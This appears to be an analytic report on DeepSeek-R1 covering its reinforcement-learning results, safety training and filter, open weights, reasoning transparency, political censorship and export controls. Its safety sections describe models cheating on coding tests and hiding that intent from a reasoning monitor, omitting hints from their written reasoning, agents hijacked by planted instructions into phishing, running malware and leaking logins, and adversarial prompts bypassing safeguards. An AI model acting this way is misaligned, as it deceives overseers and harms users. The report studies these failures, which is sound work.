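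*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on when RL adds ability. Nobody outside the developer knows what was in an ordinary model's pretraining data, so Zhang and colleagues pretrained their own small models, with 100 million parameters, entirely on artificial arithmetic word problems that needed between 2 and 10 operations. They then applied GRPO with problems of different difficulty and required every step to be correct, which excluded lucky guesses.

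On problems within the pretraining range, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, improved pass@128 by up to 42% on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. These gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or much too hard.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the setting of the word problems. RL carried skills over to a new setting when simple examples of that setting made up about 1% of the pretraining data, but not when they made up 0.1% or were absent.

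These findings could reconcile the two sides. Standard mathematics benchmarks resemble much of the text base models were trained on, so RL can add less that pass@k would detect. R1-Zero's training questions ranged up to olympiad level, and some may have been at the edge of what its base model could do. R1-Zero may therefore have gained some new ability, but the experiments can't show how much because they used tiny models and one kind of problem.

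### Replications and the trouble with Qwen

Other teams quickly reproduced the basic effect on a smaller scale. Liu and colleagues cite TinyZero, SimpleRL and Open-Reasoner-Zero as projects that had also seen answers grow longer during RL. In their own replication, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 27 hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips and reached 43.3% on AIME 2024. Yue and colleagues found that DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model was nearly 30% ahead of its base model on the same test when each gave one answer per problem. The improvement in single-answer accuracy therefore doesn't depend on anything secret in DeepSeek's method.

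Most of these projects used Qwen2.5 models, which makes the size of the improvement hard to judge. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% across five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question, 26.5% with Qwen's own prompt, and almost zero with R1-Zero's prompt. After RL it averaged 51.4%, a gain of about 25 points over its score with Qwen's prompt but only 13 over its score with the question alone. Part of the apparent learning is recovery from an unsuitable prompt. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining text included questions joined to their answers, which would make these models poor examples of RL without prior fine-tuning.

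*Spurious Rewards* (2025) showed that even random rewards improved some Qwen models. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must have come from abilities the models already had. A Qwen model's improvement after RL with correct rewards is therefore weak evidence that it learned something new.

### Whether the reasoning came from OpenAI's models

OpenAI's allegation is that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models. This could have happened deliberately, or by accident through text already on the web.

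In its reply to *Nature*'s referees, DeepSeek denied the first and partly conceded the second. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that the pretraining data came only from ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. The team says it didn't add such text intentionally in the final phase of pretraining.

The paper also gives July 2024 as the base model's knowledge cutoff, two months before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. If that is right, the web data could have included answers from GPT-4 but not from o1. But both the date and the denial come from DeepSeek itself, and they can't rule out private use of OpenAI's models at a later stage.

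To test whether RL needs such material, the team trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1. After about 10,000 steps of RL, the model reached the AIME 2024 score given earlier, nearly three times the standard instruction-tuned version's. On AIME 2025, a contest held after Qwen2-Math-7B's release, the RL-trained model scored 18.1%, compared with 4.6% for the instruction-tuned version.

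This is good evidence that RL can improve mathematical reasoning without examples from o1. It doesn't show that the model was never trained on text from earlier OpenAI models. The comparison is with the instruction-tuned version, not the base model from which RL started, so it doesn't isolate the effect of RL. The results for other Qwen models suggest that the choice of baseline matters. An experiment on Alibaba's model also can't establish what DeepSeek used to train R1, which scored far higher.

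The team blamed small size for its early models' failure to improve on the AIME, but Qwen2-Math, the model used in the control, is no larger and did improve. Its specialised mathematical training is a likely explanation for the difference.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this. RL raised the average score of Llama-3.2-3B, a small general model, from 3.3% to only 6.8% across five mathematics benchmarks. When they first pretrained the model on more mathematical text, RL raised its score from 6.0% to 14.8%. After further pretraining on questions joined to their answers, RL raised its score from almost zero to 20.7%.

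## Safety, open weights and export controls

DeepSeek used a safety reward during training to teach R1 which requests to decline, because the kind of fixed rule that can check a mathematical answer can't teach this. It also used a separate filter on its own chat service. The published weights reflect the safety training but don't include the filter.

### Safety training and the filter

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts, with responses labelled safe or unsafe under predefined guidelines. Unlike the helpfulness model, it scored each response individually, including its chain of thought. The team used it only for the last 400 steps of reinforcement learning, so safety was a small part of R1's training.

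*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes the filter in its supplement. After each turn, a program checks the user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, the service sends the exchange to DeepSeek-V3 with eleven written standards, and V3's review determines whether the service retracts the exchange. V3 does not review harmful requests that contain none of the keywords.

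Most of the standards, such as those against helping with weapons or inventing medical advice, would suit any chatbot. One requires responses to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations", without naming a place. Another forbids teaching people to bypass network restrictions.

### DeepSeek's own results

The team wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o labelled each response as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its labels matched human judgements in more than 95% of the cases the team sampled. The team then repeated the test with adversarial prompts, which are designed to bypass a model's safeguards. All figures are percentages of responses.

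| Model | Unsafe | Refused | Unsafe, adversarial | Refused, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.8 | 5.4 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| R1 | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
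| R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |

*DeepSeek-R1* rates the model's safety without the filter as "moderate", comparable to GPT-4o. That is fair for ordinary questions, but GPT-4o was the weakest of the other models on them, and the supplement's discussion of those results calls both models "relatively unsafe". R1 also came close to GPT-4o in a test across 50 languages, with a safety score of 74.2% against 75.2%. The comparison does not hold under adversarial prompts, where R1's unsafe rate was nearly three times GPT-4o's.

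The closed models may have had their own filters, so the comparison may be unequal. Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 also have open weights, though, and without a filter they gave unsafe answers to 29.7% and 36.4% of the adversarial prompts. V3 and R1 share a base model, so the difference between them must come from later training. Training on reasoning may have made R1 more likely to work through whatever it was asked, or its safety training may have been too short. The team didn't run an experiment that could distinguish between these explanations.

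The supplement also describes R1 as exceptionally good at handling questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. Its unsafe rate on these questions was 6.6% with the filter but 28.9% without it, the highest of the six models. The description therefore fits DeepSeek's service, which uses the filter, but not the weights alone.

On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, R1 scored 89.3% for safety with the filter and 35.0% without it. The team says R1 did poorly on questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics, which are less alarming than requests for help with violence. The supplement does not break the results down by topic, so it is unclear how much of the low score these questions explain.

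### Independent tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested three DeepSeek models in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, a May 2025 update of R1, was the most secure of the three. It still complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common adversarial technique, compared with 8% for the US models.

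CAISI also tested whether planted malicious instructions could divert agents from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on leading US models. In the simulation, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. DeepSeek's safety report has no comparable test.

The announcement is openly political, and in it Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calls reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But DeepSeek, which has the opposite interest, had itself found the same weakness, reporting 85.9% for the original R1 with different prompts and a different judge.

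CAISI's 2026 evaluation of a later model, V4 Pro, covered capability and cost but not safety. The research organisation FAR.AI examined that model's safeguards in *Security Stress Test* and found them brittle.

### The case for and against open weights

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell it. Researchers can therefore study the model itself without depending on what a company chooses to reveal. Liu and colleagues, for example, needed DeepSeek's weights to analyse the base model. In testimony to Congress, Julia Stoyanovich compared DeepSeek's transparency with that of other developers and argued that open academic research is important.

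Open weights still leave much about a model undisclosed. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* notes, for example, that DeepSeek's disclosures don't distinguish pages it crawled itself from existing datasets.

Another benefit is cheap access, since anyone with the hardware can run the model without paying DeepSeek. Whether DeepSeek's models are cheaper for the same quality of work depends on the model. CAISI found that one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek-V3.1 for similar performance. In NIST's later *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), V4 Pro cost less than the closest US model on five of seven benchmarks.

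The objection to open weights is that the developer loses control of the safeguards. *DeepSeek-R1* concedes that further fine-tuning could compromise a public model's protections, and adds that better reasoning can make dangerous plans more practical to carry out. The team recommends that companies running R1 add a filter like its own, but someone who wants harmful answers has no reason to add one.

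Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. A company that finds a flaw in a closed model can change the version everyone uses, but, as FAR.AI notes, nobody can patch the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. NIST reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025.

The two sides mainly disagree about how much a model adds to the harm people could do without it. DeepSeek counted unsafe responses but didn't measure whether they would help anyone cause harm, so its figures don't show how much harm the model adds. An answer that repeats a search result counts the same as one that solves a hard technical problem. The permanence of a release matters more as models improve, because misjudging a more capable model could do more damage.

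### Reading R1's reasoning

R1 shows its chain of thought, which o1 largely hid from users. If that text reliably reflected how the model reached its answer, people could check it for signs of deception or cheating.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. R1 mentioned it in 39% of these cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 25%. When the hint was presented as information obtained without authorisation, R1's rate fell to 19%. An admission in the reasoning is therefore useful evidence, but the lack of one is little evidence that the model had nothing to admit.

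R1's tone can make its reasoning seem more candid than it is, though the team attributes the vivid style mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

Two of R1's rewards also acted directly on the reasoning text. The language-consistency reward made the text easier to read, but not necessarily more accurate about how the model reached its answer. The safety reward is more concerning, because if it penalises a harmful plan in the reasoning, the model can score better by leaving the plan out without changing its behaviour.

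In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks where it could cheat, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. They had a second model read its reasoning and penalised any sign of an intention to cheat. The first model kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. The researchers recommend against putting strong training pressure directly on the chain of thought.

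No published test shows whether the same thing happened to R1. Its safety reward was active only briefly and targeted harmful content, not cheating. DeepSeek's HarmBench results suggest that the reward didn't remove most of the unsafe material from the reasoning. Without the filter, R1 scored 58.0% when the reasoning was hidden, compared with 35.0% when it was included. The reasoning often contained unsafe text that was missing from the final answer.

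### Political censorship

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering these services to the public. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and GPT-4o never did. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models.

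The gap in refusals between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. Weaker technology or different customers should have affected those questions too, so Pan and Xu think government rules are an important part of the explanation, though they caution that their study can't prove it.

Refusals can come from a model's weights or from the service that runs it. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) gives a clear example of a service filter. All three DeepSeek models it tested, including R1, returned a "Content Exists Risk" error on the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai. The questions covered topics such as revenue growth, but the company's annual report quoted a speech by Xi Jinping.

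In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) looked for censorship in R1's weights by studying the model outside DeepSeek's service. They drew up 96 topics from articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and asked the model 30 questions on each. It censored every answer on 66 of the topics. In a larger collection of about 10,000 censored responses, 97% were stock statements favourable to China and the rest were refusals. R1 gave both kinds without reasoning first.

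Naseh and colleagues built the larger collection from questions that R1 censored but three other models treated as harmless. DeepSeek-V3 censored only about 13% of them, and the smaller models distilled from R1 at most 0.3%. The distilled models learned from the same 800,000 examples as R1 but didn't go through its final RL stage, so that stage, with its safety reward, is a likely source of the censorship. The evidence is indirect, because a few censored examples among the 800,000 might have affected R1 more than the smaller models.

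A later audit reached a different conclusion. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) asked models 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics and measured how far each model's answers differed from the others'. R1 stood out clearly on DeepSeek's own service but not when hosted by Amazon. Neither version stood out on 100 questions about US politics. This suggests that DeepSeek's service was responsible for most of the censorship.

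Different methods may explain part of the conflict. Naseh and colleagues counted censored answers on topics they already expected to be sensitive, while Arbabi and Kerschbaum compared average answers with those of mostly Western models. The methods probably don't explain all of it, since censorship as pervasive as *R1dacted* reports should have shown up in the audit too. Amazon's settings may also have changed how the model behaved. Until someone runs the same questions on both, the safest reading is that the service adds censorship and the weights contain some, with the amount depending on how the model is hosted.

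Because R1's weights are open, people can modify them to remove its censorship as well as its safeguards. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes groups that fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to censored questions, which reduced its political refusals while keeping its reasoning ability.

R1's reasoning could also be slanted. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1 failed all ten questions in a benchmark about Taiwan's sovereignty, in both Chinese and English, and that its chain of thought repeated the official Chinese position. An earlier DeepSeek model had passed five of the ten in Chinese. With so few questions, the result is better evidence that R1 could reason this way than of how often it did.

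Osmonbekov (2026), writing in *Fortune*, reported on research in which the American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The difference between Chinese and American models is nevertheless large. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (December 2025), R1-0528 was the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Its answers in Chinese matched about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points.

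Later DeepSeek models have continued the pattern. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that DeepSeek refused 90.3% of English-language requests about China but only 11.1% of those about other countries. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models help with influence operations. V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China, many of which appear in mainstream reporting. A safety test that counts every refusal as a success would score the model higher for this censorship.

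### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. R1 appeared to show that the policy had failed. Human Rights in China argued in *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* that DeepSeek used much weaker chips than Western companies and still produced a competitor to o1. R1's low training cost made the argument more persuasive.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in January 2025 with the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was already falling about fourfold a year, so DeepSeek-V3 was roughly on trend. He also argued that R1 had come out when RL for reasoning was new and modest spending could bring large gains. He expected this period to be short, because companies would soon spend far more on the same method.

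Amodei also disputed that DeepSeek had few chips, citing reports that it had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. The H800, the chip used for R1, had been legal to sell to China until the US tightened its rules in October 2023. Amodei thought the controls were meant to keep China from obtaining the millions of chips that he expected the strongest models of 2026 and 2027 to need. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and so had an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't affect the point about the H800. The House Select Committee on the CCP also says in *DeepSeek Unmasked* that the company's model appears to run on advanced US chips. R1 is therefore poor evidence that China can do without them.

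Later results show DeepSeek still fairly close to the frontier. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models in spring 2026, while DeepSeek's own tests suggested about two. Export controls may have slowed Chinese developers without keeping them far behind, but the lag alone doesn't show how large it would have been without the controls. It also matters whether DeepSeek learned from US models' outputs, as OpenAI alleges, because chip controls don't prevent that.
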